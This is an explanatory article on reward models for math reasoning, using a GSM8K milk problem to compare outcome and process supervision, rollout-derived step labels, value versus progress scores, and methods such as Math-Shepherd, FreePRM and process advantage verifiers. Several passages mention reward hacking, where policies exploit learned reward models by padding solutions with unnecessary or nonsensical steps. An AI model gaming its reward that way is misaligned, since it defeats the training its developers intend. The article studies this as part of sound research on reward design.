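# Reward models that combine final-answer and step-by-step signals, and the limits they inherit from final answers

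## Rewarding answers and rewarding steps

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores another model's output. In mathematics that output is usually a written solution, and the score can be based on the final answer, the individual reasoning steps, or both. A computer can easily check a final answer, but checking the steps has traditionally required a person who understands the problem. Developers have therefore looked for ways to score every step using only answer checks, and for ways to combine step scores with answer checks in training.

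### One problem in four steps

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, released GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 word problems that a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve. One of them concerns a Mrs. Lim, who keeps cows. She got 68 gallons of milk yesterday morning, 82 gallons yesterday evening, and 18 gallons fewer this morning than yesterday morning. After selling some of it she has 24 gallons left. At 3.50 dollars a gallon, how much did she earn? The solution takes four steps:

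1. This morning's milk: 68 − 18 = 50 gallons.
2. All the milk: 68 + 82 + 50 = 200 gallons.
3. Milk sold: 200 − 24 = 176 gallons.
4. Revenue: 176 × 3.50 = 616 dollars.

Suppose that a language model, called the *policy*, writes this solution. A *step* is one segment of a solution, usually a line or a paragraph, and a *prefix* is the problem together with the steps written so far. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) describes the policy as taking a prefix and producing the next step. The policy does this with some randomness, so from the problem and the first two lines above, it may write the correct third line on one attempt and "200 + 24 = 224" on another. The second attempt then ends at 784 dollars. A *rollout* is one such continuation, sampled from a prefix through to a final answer.

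An *answer checker* is a program or model that compares a final answer with a reference answer. Every answer in GSM8K is an integer, so Uesato and colleagues could test whether the two strings were identical. Other problem sets need a checker that treats 1/2 and 0.5 as equal. For Mrs. Lim's milk, the checker accepts 616 and rejects 784, and nothing else in the solution affects the result.

Unlike the checker, a reward model doesn't need the reference answer, so it is useful on problems that nobody has solved yet. The simplest way to use one is *best-of-N* sampling. The policy writes N solutions, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring one is the output. Cobbe and colleagues mostly used N = 100. When they tried larger numbers with a smaller model, accuracy rose until about N = 400 and then began to fall. Their explanation was that a large enough search finds incorrect solutions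 that the reward model scores highly. A reward model's mistakes therefore matter more when its scores are used to choose among more solutions.

Unlike best-of-N, *reinforcement learning* changes the policy. The policy writes solutions, each solution earns a number called a reward, and training makes the solutions with higher rewards more probable. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) summarises the version that uses an answer checker as a short cycle of sampling several answers to many questions, adjusting the model towards the correct ones, and repeating with the same questions. This version is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. According to Lambert, the whole industry made it a priority soon after the first successful reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1.

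Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, gives every word of a solution the same weight in the update, so with an answer-only reward it treats correct and faulty steps alike. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how that weight is calculated. The policy writes a group of solutions to the same problem, and each solution's weight is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of eight solutions to the milk problem reach 616 and earn a reward of 1, while the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct solution gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. In the attempt that ended at 784, the two correct opening lines therefore get the same negative weight as the faulty third.

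### Outcome supervision and process supervision

*Outcome supervision* is training feedback that depends only on whether the final answer is correct. *Process supervision* is training feedback on each step of the reasoning. Both terms apply to training a policy and to training a reward model. Their use for reward models needs care, because a reward model's training labels affect every score it later produces.

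An *outcome reward model* (ORM) is trained to predict whether a solution's final answer is correct. Cobbe and colleagues built the first well-known one for GSM8K and called it a "verifier". A *process reward model* (PRM) scores each step. Uesato and colleagues trained one of each and compared them. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) did the same on harder problems.

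It is tempting to suppose that the two are different machines. In Uesato and colleagues' version they are nearly the same one. After each step, the model predicts either "correct" or "incorrect". If *p* is the probability it gives to "correct" and *y* is the label (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect), training minimises

−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

over all the steps. This penalty is small when the model gives high probability to the right label and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The ORM and the PRM differ in where *y* comes from. Here are the labels for the solution that went wrong at the third line:

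| Step | Label under outcome supervision | Label under process supervision |
|---|---|---|
| 68 − 18 = 50 | 0 | 1 |
| 68 + 82 + 50 = 200 | 0 | 1 |
| 200 + 24 = 224 | 0 | 0 |
| 224 × 3.50 = 784 | 0 | 0 |

Every row in the middle column has the same label because that label describes the whole solution. The right-hand column shows where somebody located the error. The last line multiplies correctly but uses the wrong number, and it is marked incorrect because Uesato and colleagues marked every step from the first major mistake onwards as incorrect. For the solution that ends at 616, both columns would have a 1 in every row.

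An ORM of this kind also produces a score after every step, and Cobbe and colleagues' verifier made a prediction after every token, the word-sized unit in which language models read and write. So step-by-step scores alone are not enough to tell what kind of supervision a model was trained with.

Using a PRM for best-of-N requires combining the step scores into one score for each solution. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, which gives the model's estimate of the probability that every step is correct. If the four lines of the faulty solution scored 0.98, 0.95, 0.30 and 0.60, the solution would score about 0.17. Lightman and colleagues also tried using the lowest step score.

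### What the labels cost

Once a problem has a reference answer, outcome labels require little beyond the computing time to generate solutions. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems, which gave them about 750,000 labelled solutions without anyone reading them. Uesato and colleagues put the human input at one to four tokens per question for a final answer, compared with hundreds for a written-out solution. Yang and colleagues make the same point about reinforcement learning, where a policy generates far more solutions than people could inspect.

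The best-known collection of step labels is PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues made from solutions to MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. Human labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for ambiguous cases, such as a step that is technically valid but a poor suggestion. The raw collection has 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. Without the quality-control items and unfinished tasks, it has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or roughly eleven per solution.

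The researchers put much of their effort into finding labellers and keeping them consistent. Candidates for the main phase first labelled 30 test items, and the researchers admitted only those who matched their own labels at least 75 percent of the time. They also mixed test items into the ordinary work to identify labellers whose quality was slipping. To economise, the researchers had labellers in the main phase stop at the first wrong step, and mostly showed them solutions that had a wrong final answer but scored highly with the best PRM so far. Each of these solutions had to contain at least one error that the PRM had missed. The labels were still too expensive to collect again under different conditions, so the researchers used their largest PRM in place of people for their controlled comparisons. They trained their ORM on a set of solutions about ten times as large as PRM800K, labelled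 by automatic answer checking.

Uesato and colleagues had a similar experience on the easier GSM8K problems. Of 91 candidates, 21 passed the qualifying test. The researchers then discarded about a fifth of the data, largely because some annotators disagreed too often with others, and kept 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. On the training data, pairs of annotators agreed 92 percent of the time about where the first mistake was. The evaluation data contained only solutions with correct final answers, and annotators judged whether each whole solution was sound. They agreed 87 percent of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was only 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The researchers' explanation is that a wrong answer usually comes with a fairly clear mistake, whereas errors on the way to a right answer can be subtle. The weak agreement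 is a problem because solutions with right answers are where human judgement could add something to an answer check.

Labeling steps by hand also takes more work as the mathematics gets harder. For *LSR-Ben* (2026), a test set for PRMs in logic and science, annotators needed about ten minutes per item and earned two dollars for each. In *Hard2Verify*, by Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), experts spent more than 500 hours grading 1,860 steps in 200 model-written solutions to recent olympiad-level problems, or about a quarter of an hour per step, including several rounds of review. *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, by Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), calls human step labels "resource-intensive and limited in scale" and describes a large body of work that tries to do without them.

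Final-answer labels are easy to collect, but they give the learner very little information about a long solution, and they exist only where there is a short answer to check, which a proof lacks. A correct answer also doesn't guarantee a correct solution. Cobbe and colleagues already noted that some of their solutions reached the right number by flawed reasoning and were still labeled correct.

### Two places to mix the signals

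A developer can combine answer and step signals when preparing the labels for a reward model. An *outcome-derived step label* is a step's label computed from the correctness of final answers, without examining the step itself. One way to compute it is to sample rollouts from the prefix that ends with the step and measure how often they reach the reference answer. The result looks like process supervision because each step has its own label, and a reward model trained on these labels scores each step separately. Lambert remarks that this "blends multiple ideas" but still recommends calling the model a process reward model (PRM), as long as its training uses a label for each step. That is a reasonable convention, but it means that readers can't tell from the name whether anyone judged the steps.

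The other meeting place is the reward that a policy receives during reinforcement learning. Here the developer already has a step score and an answer checker and combines their outputs. The simplest recipe is a weighted sum:

reward = λ × (step score) + (1 − λ) × (answer check)

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. Take a solution to the milk problem that is sound until a slip in the final multiplication, and suppose that its four steps score 0.97, 0.96, 0.95 and 0.10, for an average of about 0.75. The answer check gives 0. With λ = 0.5 the solution earns about 0.37, whereas the answer check alone would have given it nothing. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compares several mixtures of this sort with answer-only and step-only rewards.

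Combining the two in this way is meant to let each make up for a weakness in the other. *VeriGate* (2026), which proposes one such method, describes the answer check as reliable when the checker is trustworthy, but unable to show which steps helped. A PRM supplies that detail, but it is a learned model with biases that a policy can discover and exploit (*reward hacking*).

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, uses the word "hybrid" for systems that combine outcome and process rewards. Here the word also covers systems that derive step labels from outcomes. A developer can do either without the other. For example, a developer can combine an answer check with a PRM trained on human step labels, so that the reward draws on two separate sources of evidence. A PRM trained on outcome-derived labels can also rank solutions in best-of-N without an answer check. When a developer does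 both, every term in the weighted sum depends on comparing final answers with a reference answer.

In that last case, a person who looks at "200 + 24 = 224" can see that the leftover milk should be subtracted from the total, whereas an outcome-derived label records only how solutions containing that line turned out. Human labels can also be influenced by final answers. Lightman and colleagues' labellers could see the correct final answer. Uesato and colleagues gave their annotators a full reference solution, and they point out that a person who rates a step may really be deferring to its outcome. Labels should therefore be judged by the evidence behind them, whoever or whatever produced them. For any hybrid whose step signal is calculated from final answers, the question is whether that signal carries any information about the steps that the answers alone do not.

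## Three things a step score can mean: correctness, chance of success and progress

Process reward models predict different things. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) note in a footnote to *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* that some researchers use the name for a model that judges whether each step is correct, and others for a model that estimates how likely the partial solution is to end in the right answer. In a third use, the score is how much a step changes that likelihood. The three scores mostly agree on easy problems with error-free solutions, but they diverge on hard problems and in solutions with mistakes, where a step score would be most useful.

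### Definitions

*Step correctness* is whether a step is true and follows from what comes before it. After the first two lines of the milk problem, "200 − 24 = 176" is correct as the amount sold, but "200 + 24 = 224" is not, even though the arithmetic is right. Judging correctness requires only the problem, the earlier lines and the step itself, so it doesn't depend on which policy will write the rest.

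*Value* is about the rest. Let s₀ be the bare problem and sₜ the prefix after t steps. For a policy π that finishes the solution,

Vπ(sₜ) = the probability that π, continuing from sₜ, reaches the correct final answer.

*Progress*, which reinforcement-learning researchers call the *advantage*, is the change in value that a step brings about:

Aπ(t) = Vπ(sₜ) − Vπ(sₜ₋₁).

Many papers also use the *Q-value*, the probability of success after taking a given step from a given prefix. Since taking a step only appends it to the prefix, the Q-value of step t equals Vπ(sₜ), the value after the step.

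Both formulas depend on the policy π, so the same prefix can have different values under different policies. Suppose that one policy finishes correctly from some prefix one time in ten, so the value is 0.1. A second policy samples four continuations from the first and keeps a correct one if there is any. From the same prefix, it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34. A PRM that had learned the 0.34 perfectly would overestimate the first policy's chance of success by 0.24. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) splits a PRM's error into two parts. The first is the gap between the score and the true value under the policy that wrote the rollouts for the training labels. The second, which it calls "policy uncertainty", is the gap between that true value and the value under the policy now in use. Better training on the same labels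 can shrink only the first part. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) also defines the probability of success relative to a specific language model, and reports that leading PRMs often overestimate it.

Progress depends on the policy in another way, because the value before a step is already an average over the steps the policy might write next. Suppose that after two lines of the milk problem, the policy writes the correct third line 90 percent of the time and then succeeds with probability 0.95. The rest of the time it writes a faulty line and then succeeds with probability 0.05. The value before the third line is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86, so the correct line makes progress of only 0.09 and the faulty one −0.81. A policy's progress is always zero when averaged over its own choices. A step that it nearly always gets right therefore receives almost no credit, however essential the step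 is to the solution.

### Labelling rules

People who label steps by hand come closest to judging correctness, but their instructions usually include other criteria. Uesato and colleagues told annotators to find the first "major mistake", meaning a step that states something incorrect or that a solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. The second condition, like value, depends on what can happen after the step, but it concerns what is possible for any solver rather than how often a particular policy succeeds. Every step after the first major mistake also counts as incorrect, so each label describes all the steps so far.

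Lightman and colleagues asked whether a step was "correct and reasonable". Their negative label covers steps that are incorrect or unreasonable, so a true but unreasonable statement can get a negative label. A developer can later count steps labeled neutral as good or bad. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) counted them as good in *DuaShepherd*, arguing that the two classes then differ mostly in correctness.

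*VersaPRM* (2025), which describes a PRM for several subjects, gives more detailed rules. A "GOOD" step must be accurate, easy to verify, appropriate to its context and a sensible move. A true step that only repeats earlier information is "OK". A step that would take extensive effort to check is "BAD", even if it is true.

These guides differ on some ordinary situations. A sensible approach that leads nowhere can be GOOD in *VersaPRM*, whereas Uesato and colleagues' annotators should mark it as a major mistake if the solver has to undo it. *VersaPRM* also lets a later step be GOOD because it corrects an earlier one, which Uesato and colleagues' rule doesn't allow. Lightman and colleagues' labels stop at the first mistake. Gadetsky and colleagues stop there too, because they consider it unclear what correctness means after that. A correctness label therefore depends on the annotation rules,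 though not on who finishes the solution.

### Hard cases

The table below uses made-up values for a single policy. In its last two rows, the policy adds up the milk as 68 + 82 + 50 = 210, which is ten too high, and then writes 210 − 24 = 176, which is ten too low. The errors cancel, so the solution still reaches the right answer of 616 dollars.

| Step | Correct? | Value before | Value after | Progress |
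|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound step on a problem the policy rarely solves | Yes | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Slip that the policy often repairs later | No | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| True but useless restatement of the question | Yes | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| "68 + 82 + 50 = 210" | No | 0.70 | 0.10 | −0.60 |
| "210 − 24 = 176" | No | 0.10 | 0.95 | +0.85 |

The repairable slip has four times the value of the sound step (0.40 against 0.10), so any threshold between those numbers accepts the wrong step and rejects the correct one. Most of the difference arises because one problem is harder for this policy than the other. Scoring by progress removes the problem's difficulty from the comparison and ranks the sound step above the slip.

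Progress gives the same zero to the restatement (for example, "Mrs. Lim has 24 gallons left"). A developer turning progress into a yes-or-no label must decide whether zero is good enough, which means either accepting padding or rejecting sound work on hard problems. Value has a different fault, because it gives the restatement 0.60 even though the step adds nothing.

The cancelling errors are a worse problem. The false line "210 − 24 = 176" has the highest progress score in the table. If the policy had written "the total should be 200, so 200 − 24 = 176", its chance of finishing correctly and the step's progress score would have been about the same. Neither value nor progress can distinguish correcting an error from accidentally cancelling it if both leave the policy in an equally good position.

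An experiment by Wu and colleagues suggests how much the choice of target matters. They trained two PRMs from the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one on the human-labelled PRM800K and the other on Math-Shepherd, whose step labels come from rollouts and so reflect the chance of reaching the right answer. They tested both on *ProcessBench*, a benchmark in which a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or say that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed solutions and on sound ones.

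| Model | GSM8K problems | Omni-MATH problems | Average over four problem sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on PRM800K | 61.2 | 51.0 | 57.5 |
| Trained on Math-Shepherd | 60.3 | 4.1 | 25.3 |
| The two scores multiplied | 74.5 | 55.2 | 63.0 |

The two models perform about equally on the school-level GSM8K problems, but the one trained on rollout labels is nearly useless on Omni-MATH, the hardest set. This is roughly what one would expect if that model had learned value. Wu and colleagues treated any score below 0.5 as an error, and a correct opening to an olympiad problem may well have a value below 0.5. The datasets also differ in other ways, so the definition of the label may not explain the whole gap.

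The same two models were much closer at choosing among finished solutions. When each picked the best of 64 solutions to problems from MATH, both reached 47.2 percent with a Mistral-7B policy, and the rollout-trained model was slightly ahead with a Qwen policy (82.0 against 80.8 percent). A developer who tested only for correct final answers would have had little reason to suspect that one of the models couldn't find mistakes. Multiplying the two models' scores improved results in all of these comparisons. Wu and colleagues interpret the product as the probability that the steps are correct and the solution will succeed. That interpretation requires the second factor to be the chance of success given that the steps are correct, which rollouts don't measure, but the product evidently works as a heuristic.

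Several researchers use changes in a score as a stand-in for correctness. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) does this on ProcessBench by subtracting the score at the end of the previous step from the score at the end of the current one, with a threshold tuned on the GSM8K part of the benchmark. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses relative progress to label steps in writing software tests. A manual check of 450 step labels confirmed 404 and corrected 46. That is decent agreement, though people who review an existing label may be inclined to let it stand. The labelling rule also needs an exception for difficult problems. If the value before a step is zero, the value after it must be at least 0.5, so a sound step that raised the policy's chance of success from 0 to 0.3 would count as bad.

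### Adding up the step rewards

When every step earns a reward, reinforcement learning tries to maximise the total, so a score that looks reasonable for each step can still add up to a bad objective. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that this can happen with Q-values but not with advantages.

Let μ be any policy at all, good or bad, and let J(π) be the average true reward that a policy π earns. Jia and colleagues show that if the advantages under μ serve as the step rewards, the average total that π earns is

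J(π) − J(μ).

The subtracted term doesn't depend on π, so a policy that maximises the sum of advantages also maximises the true reward. In this sense, any policy's advantage is an optimal process reward.

For written solutions the proof is a few lines of arithmetic. Take a solution with n steps. Writing a step turns one prefix into exactly one longer prefix, so the value after step 1 is also the value before step 2, and so on down the page. The sum of the advantages is

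[Vμ(s₁) − Vμ(s₀)] + [Vμ(s₂) − Vμ(s₁)] + … + [Vμ(sₙ) − Vμ(sₙ₋₁)].

Every value except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel in what is called a *telescoping* sum. Once the final answer is written, its correctness is fixed, so Vμ(sₙ) equals the answer check R, which is 1 or 0. The total is therefore R − Vμ(s₀). This result requires each step to determine the next prefix completely. If a tool returned an unpredictable result between two steps, the value could change without any step causing it, and the sum would need extra terms for those chance changes.

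Q-values don't cancel like this. Jia and colleagues' counterexample has two decisions, which we can picture as choosing method B or C and then carrying it out carefully or carelessly. Method B gives a reward of 1 if done carefully and 0 if done carelessly. Method C gives 2/3 if done carefully and 1/2 if done carelessly. The policy μ that supplies the Q-values always chooses B and is always careless, even when it has to finish C.

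| Choices | True reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, careful | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| B, careless | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| C, careful | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| C, careless | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

Since μ would botch method B, choosing B has a Q-value of 0 and choosing C has a Q-value of 1/2. That head start is enough to make careful C look best, at 7/6, and a policy trained on this total ends up with 2/3 when it could have had 1. The sum counts the prospects of method C twice, once when the policy chooses it and again when the policy carries it out. The advantages add up to the true reward in every row. (They match it exactly because μ itself earns nothing, so J(μ) = 0.)

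The guarantee applies only to totals. For the first decision, the advantage of C is 1/2 and that of B is 0, so a search procedure that always took the step with the most progress would choose wrongly in this example too. The guarantee also weakens when the advantages are estimates. The possible loss grows with the number of steps and the estimation error, and is larger when the data rarely includes the steps a good policy would take. "Optimal" means optimal for whatever reward the calculation started from. If that reward is an answer check, the best policy is the one with the most correct final answers, whether or not its reasoning is sound.

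Summing values also rewards padding, a known problem in training with step rewards. If restating the question has a value of 0.60, each repetition adds another 0.60 to the total but nothing to a sum of advantages. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) found that policies trained against popular reward models produced nonsensical text or unnecessary reasoning steps. It proposed clipping the rewards and using a "Delta" mechanism that keeps the total bounded. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites other studies in which policies added many correct but unnecessary steps without getting more answers right. Policies could exploit a PRM that measured only correctness in the same way if training summed its scores.

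### Progress under a separate prover

The best-known method built on progress, which Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Rewarding Progress*, predates Jia and colleagues' proof. PRMs trained on automatic labels had improved reinforcement learning by only 1 to 2 percent over outcome reward models, and Setlur and colleagues argued that these PRMs had the wrong target. In their view, a step reward exists to help a policy find correct final answers, and a policy may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way to one. They therefore rejected step correctness as the goal and designed the rest of their method around helping the policy reach correct answers.

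Their objection to Q-values concerned search. A *beam search* extends several partial solutions at once and keeps only the most promising few. In their example, one candidate step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 but starts from a strong prefix, and another raises it by 0.20 from a weaker prefix. A search that ranks by Q-value keeps the harmful step and drops the helpful one. They therefore scored each step by

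Qπ + α × Aμ,

where π is the policy in training, μ is a separate policy that they call the *prover*, and α sets the weight of the progress term. A *process advantage verifier* (PAV) is a model trained to predict Aμ.

The prover μ has to differ from the policy π, because π's own progress adds no new information. If μ = π, the score becomes Qπ + α(Qπ − V), or (1 + α)Qπ − αV, where V is the value of the prefix before the step. V doesn't depend on which step the policy chooses next, so the V term doesn't affect the average update. The average update is therefore the same as in ordinary outcome training with a larger step size.

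A very weak or very strong prover is no use, because it fails or succeeds from every step and the progress measured with it is always near zero. For example, if the policy restates the question, a strong prover is just as likely to solve the problem afterwards as before. When Setlur and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with the Q-values of strong provers, the policies learned only to rephrase the question and never solved it.

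The best-of-K versions of π that Setlur and colleagues used as provers show the effect in numbers. With a perfect checker, such a prover turns a value of q into 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ. Take two candidate steps after which π succeeds with probability 0.05 and 0.15:

| Prover | Value after the worse step | Value after the better step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| π itself | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Best of 4 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
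| Best of 32 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Best of 128 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.001 |

The useful range is different on an easier problem. For steps with values of 0.4 and 0.6 under π, best-of-4 already shrinks the difference from 0.20 to about 0.10. In Setlur and colleagues' theory, provers should be *complementary* to the policy. Progress measured under the prover should vary a lot across the steps the policy might take, and the prover's ranking of those steps should not conflict too badly with the policy's own. A prover can meet both conditions and still be weaker than the policy it helps.

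They tested this first on a toy task, in which a small network had to produce a hidden sequence of five numbers. Only provers of middling strength helped. They then fine-tuned Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on MATH. In beam search, best-of-4 was a better prover than best-of-2 or best-of-32, and the 27-billion-parameter policy gained more from the 9-billion-parameter prover than from a prover of its own size. Search with PAVs was more than 8 percent more accurate than choosing among complete solutions with an ORM. In reinforcement learning, PAV rewards raised accuracy by more than 7 percent over outcome-only training and reached the same accuracy with about a sixth of the samples. The smallest model was the best prover for both policies trained this way. All these figures count correct final answers, so they are evidence that progress helps a policy find answers but little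 evidence about whether the steps were sound.

Jia and colleagues' result that any policy's advantages will work describes where perfect optimisation would end up. Setlur and colleagues were concerned with how quickly training gets there, so the two need not conflict. A prover that nearly always succeeds has advantages close to zero until a wrong final answer appears, when its value drops from about 1 to 0. The advantages still add up to the right total, but almost all of the credit falls on the last line, which is little better than having no step rewards.

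The update itself also differs, because Setlur and colleagues' formula credits a step only with its own progress. If training instead credited each step with all the progress from there to the end of the solution, the sum would telescope to R minus the value before the step, which is the outcome less a number that the step can't affect. Crediting only the step's own progress allows the formula to reinforce a helpful step in a solution that ends in a wrong answer, but it also means that Jia and colleagues' guarantee about sums doesn't carry over directly.

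Setlur and colleagues left open how to choose a good prover as the policy changes during training. Later work has mostly changed where progress applies or how to measure it. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) measures it over whole attempts within a long chain of reasoning, and its prover can be the same model, made to stop thinking and give its best guess. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, avoid rollouts by measuring how much a step raises the model's probability for the right answer compared with some wrong ones. They also compared two older labels by training the same 4-billion-parameter model on each: plain rollout values and Setlur and colleagues' combined reward. The combined reward scored 49.6 against 38.8 on PRMBench, a benchmark for step-level judgement, and 47.2 against 45.4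 on MATH problems, but producing its labels took 2.38 times as many tokens. Their own label scored 58.8 on PRMBench. So progress seems to carry more information about individual steps than value does, at least with these models.

### The total reward of a false-positive solution

A *false-positive solution* has the correct final answer and at least one unsound step. The milk solution with two cancelling slips is one. Here it is next to the sound solution, with values under one policy that starts with a 0.60 chance of solving the problem:

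| | Sound solution: value after step | Progress | Cancelling errors: value after step | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This morning's milk | 0.70 | +0.10 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| All the milk | 0.85 | +0.15 | 0.10 | −0.60 |
| Milk sold | 0.95 | +0.10 | 0.95 | +0.85 |
| Revenue | 1.00 | +0.05 | 1.00 | +0.05 |
| Total | | +0.40 | | +0.40 |

Both solutions earn 1 − 0.60 = 0.40. Any other solution that reaches 616 would earn the same, and any that reaches 784 would earn −0.60, regardless of how many of its lines were right. *OPPO* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) states that the total credit depends only on the outcome and the starting value. GRPO spreads this total evenly over the text, as the paper notes, while progress rewards spread it unevenly.

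Redistributing credit among steps can still help. If training treats each step separately, the −0.60 discourages the policy from writing "= 210", which is a real mistake. But the same scheme gives its largest reward to "210 − 24 = 176", which is also false. It also doesn't penalise an unsound step that doesn't lower the chance of success. A policy that guessed "176 gallons sold" without any working would get a high progress score.

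Some recent methods give up even the local penalty. Li and colleagues keep a running estimate of the probability of success and use changes in it to set the size of each token's credit. They tie the sign of every token's credit to the final outcome, so the answer checker alone determines which solutions training reinforces. In a solution that reaches 616, the faulty addition can receive less credit than its neighbours, but training will not penalise it. In *RREDCoT*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) also redistribute a final reward according to successive differences in estimated value. They estimate value from the model's probability for a reference answer and a reference solution, and they acknowledge that the differences could become "nonsensical" when a problem has several very different good solutions.

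With a trained PRM in place of exact values, the differences still telescope to the model's last score minus its first. The model could give the solution with cancelling errors a low total if it scored the finished text well below 1. That score would be wrong as an estimate of value, because the finished text already contains the correct answer.

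## How step labels are derived from final answers

To score steps without human graders, a developer starts with a set of solutions and checks the final answer of each. Each check gives one yes or no for the whole solution, which the developer must turn into a label for every step. The method that uses the least computation copies the result to every step. Another uses more computation to complete each partial solution many times and check each final answer. Newer methods avoid these extra completions by calculating step scores from the probabilities a language model assigns to text.

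### Copying the outcome to every step

Cobbe and colleagues trained their token-by-token verifier by copying each solution's final-answer label to every token. The correct line "68 − 18 = 50" gets a 0 in the attempt at the milk problem that ends at 784, but a 1 in attempts that end at 616. The penalty over all these examples is smallest when the model predicts the average label. If three quarters of the training solutions that begin with this line succeed, the ideal prediction after it is 0.75, which is the value of the prefix under the policy that wrote the solutions. Copying is therefore a rollout method in which the rest of the solution is the only rollout from each prefix.

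The averaging depends on the same prefix appearing in many solutions. A hundred solutions to one problem may contain many copies of a common first line but few of any particular third line, so for later steps the model has to generalise from similar prefixes. Cobbe and colleagues compared this verifier with one that made a single prediction at the end of the solution. The token-by-token version learned more slowly but eventually performed better, and it was still improving late in training, when the other had begun to overfit. They suggest that predicting throughout encourages a model to judge the reasoning instead of memorising final answers. However, they also found that verifiers much smaller than the solution-writing model still worked well, and suspected that verifiers often rely on "relatively coarse heuristics".

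*FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also copies the outcome to every step, but it adds a third state for uncertainty, called the *buffer*. For each step, the model divides its probability among "right", "wrong" and the buffer. If the copied label is 1, training raises the combined probability of "right" and the buffer. If the label is 0, it raises that of "wrong" and the buffer. A model could satisfy this rule by putting all its probability in the buffer, so training counts the buffer at random at each step, with a chance equal to the buffer probability.

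Suppose the model gives the correct first line of the failed milk solution 0.3 for "right", 0.1 for "wrong" and 0.6 for the buffer. The label copied from the final answer is 0, or "wrong". The penalty is −log 0.7, or 0.36, when the buffer is added to "wrong" and −log 0.1, or 2.30, when it isn't, for a weighted average of about 1.14. A model without a buffer that favoured "right" by the same three to one would have a penalty of 1.39. The buffer therefore reduces the pressure to learn the wrong label but doesn't remove it.

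The paper's proof that the switch prevents an all-buffer model contains a sign error. The derived loss falls steeply as the buffer probability rises, which would push training towards the all-buffer solution. The support for the switch is therefore experimental. With a fifth of the training data, a model without the switch averaged 28.5 on ProcessBench, and adding the switch raised this to 34.3. Sun and colleagues then tripled the weight of the last step, for which they allow no buffer, and the average rose to 49.1. Most of the gain came from this added weight on the last step, whose label is the most closely tied to the final answer.

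Trained on all the data, FreePRM scored 53.0, against 28.9 for a similar model trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels and 56.5 for one trained on the human labels of PRM800K. Surprisingly, FreePRM's labels did much better than the rollout labels, though they take less work to produce. But FreePRM's score also varied erratically with the amount of data, falling from 49.1 with a fifth of it to 41.7 with two fifths, so differences of a few points between such models may mean little.

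### Finishing the solution many times

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, introduced the rollout method that most later work uses or tries to improve on. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate it, they give the prefix that ends with the step to a *completer*, a language model that writes N rollouts from there. If the rollouts end in the answers a₁, …, a_N and the reference answer is a\*, there are two ways to turn them into a label:

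hard label = 1 if aⱼ = a\* for at least one rollout j, and 0 otherwise

soft label = (number of rollouts with aⱼ = a\*) / N

Here is how the two rules might label the failed milk solution, with invented results for eight rollouts per step:

| Step | Correct rollouts | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 − 18 = 50 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 68 + 82 + 50 = 200 | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 200 + 24 = 224 | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |
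| 224 × 3.50 = 784 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

Both rules give credit to the two correct opening lines, which copying the final-answer label would have marked 0. They disagree about the third line. The hard rule marks it correct because one rollout redid the subtraction to take the leftover milk off the total, and that rule needs only one success. The last line completes the solution, so its label is the result of the original answer check.

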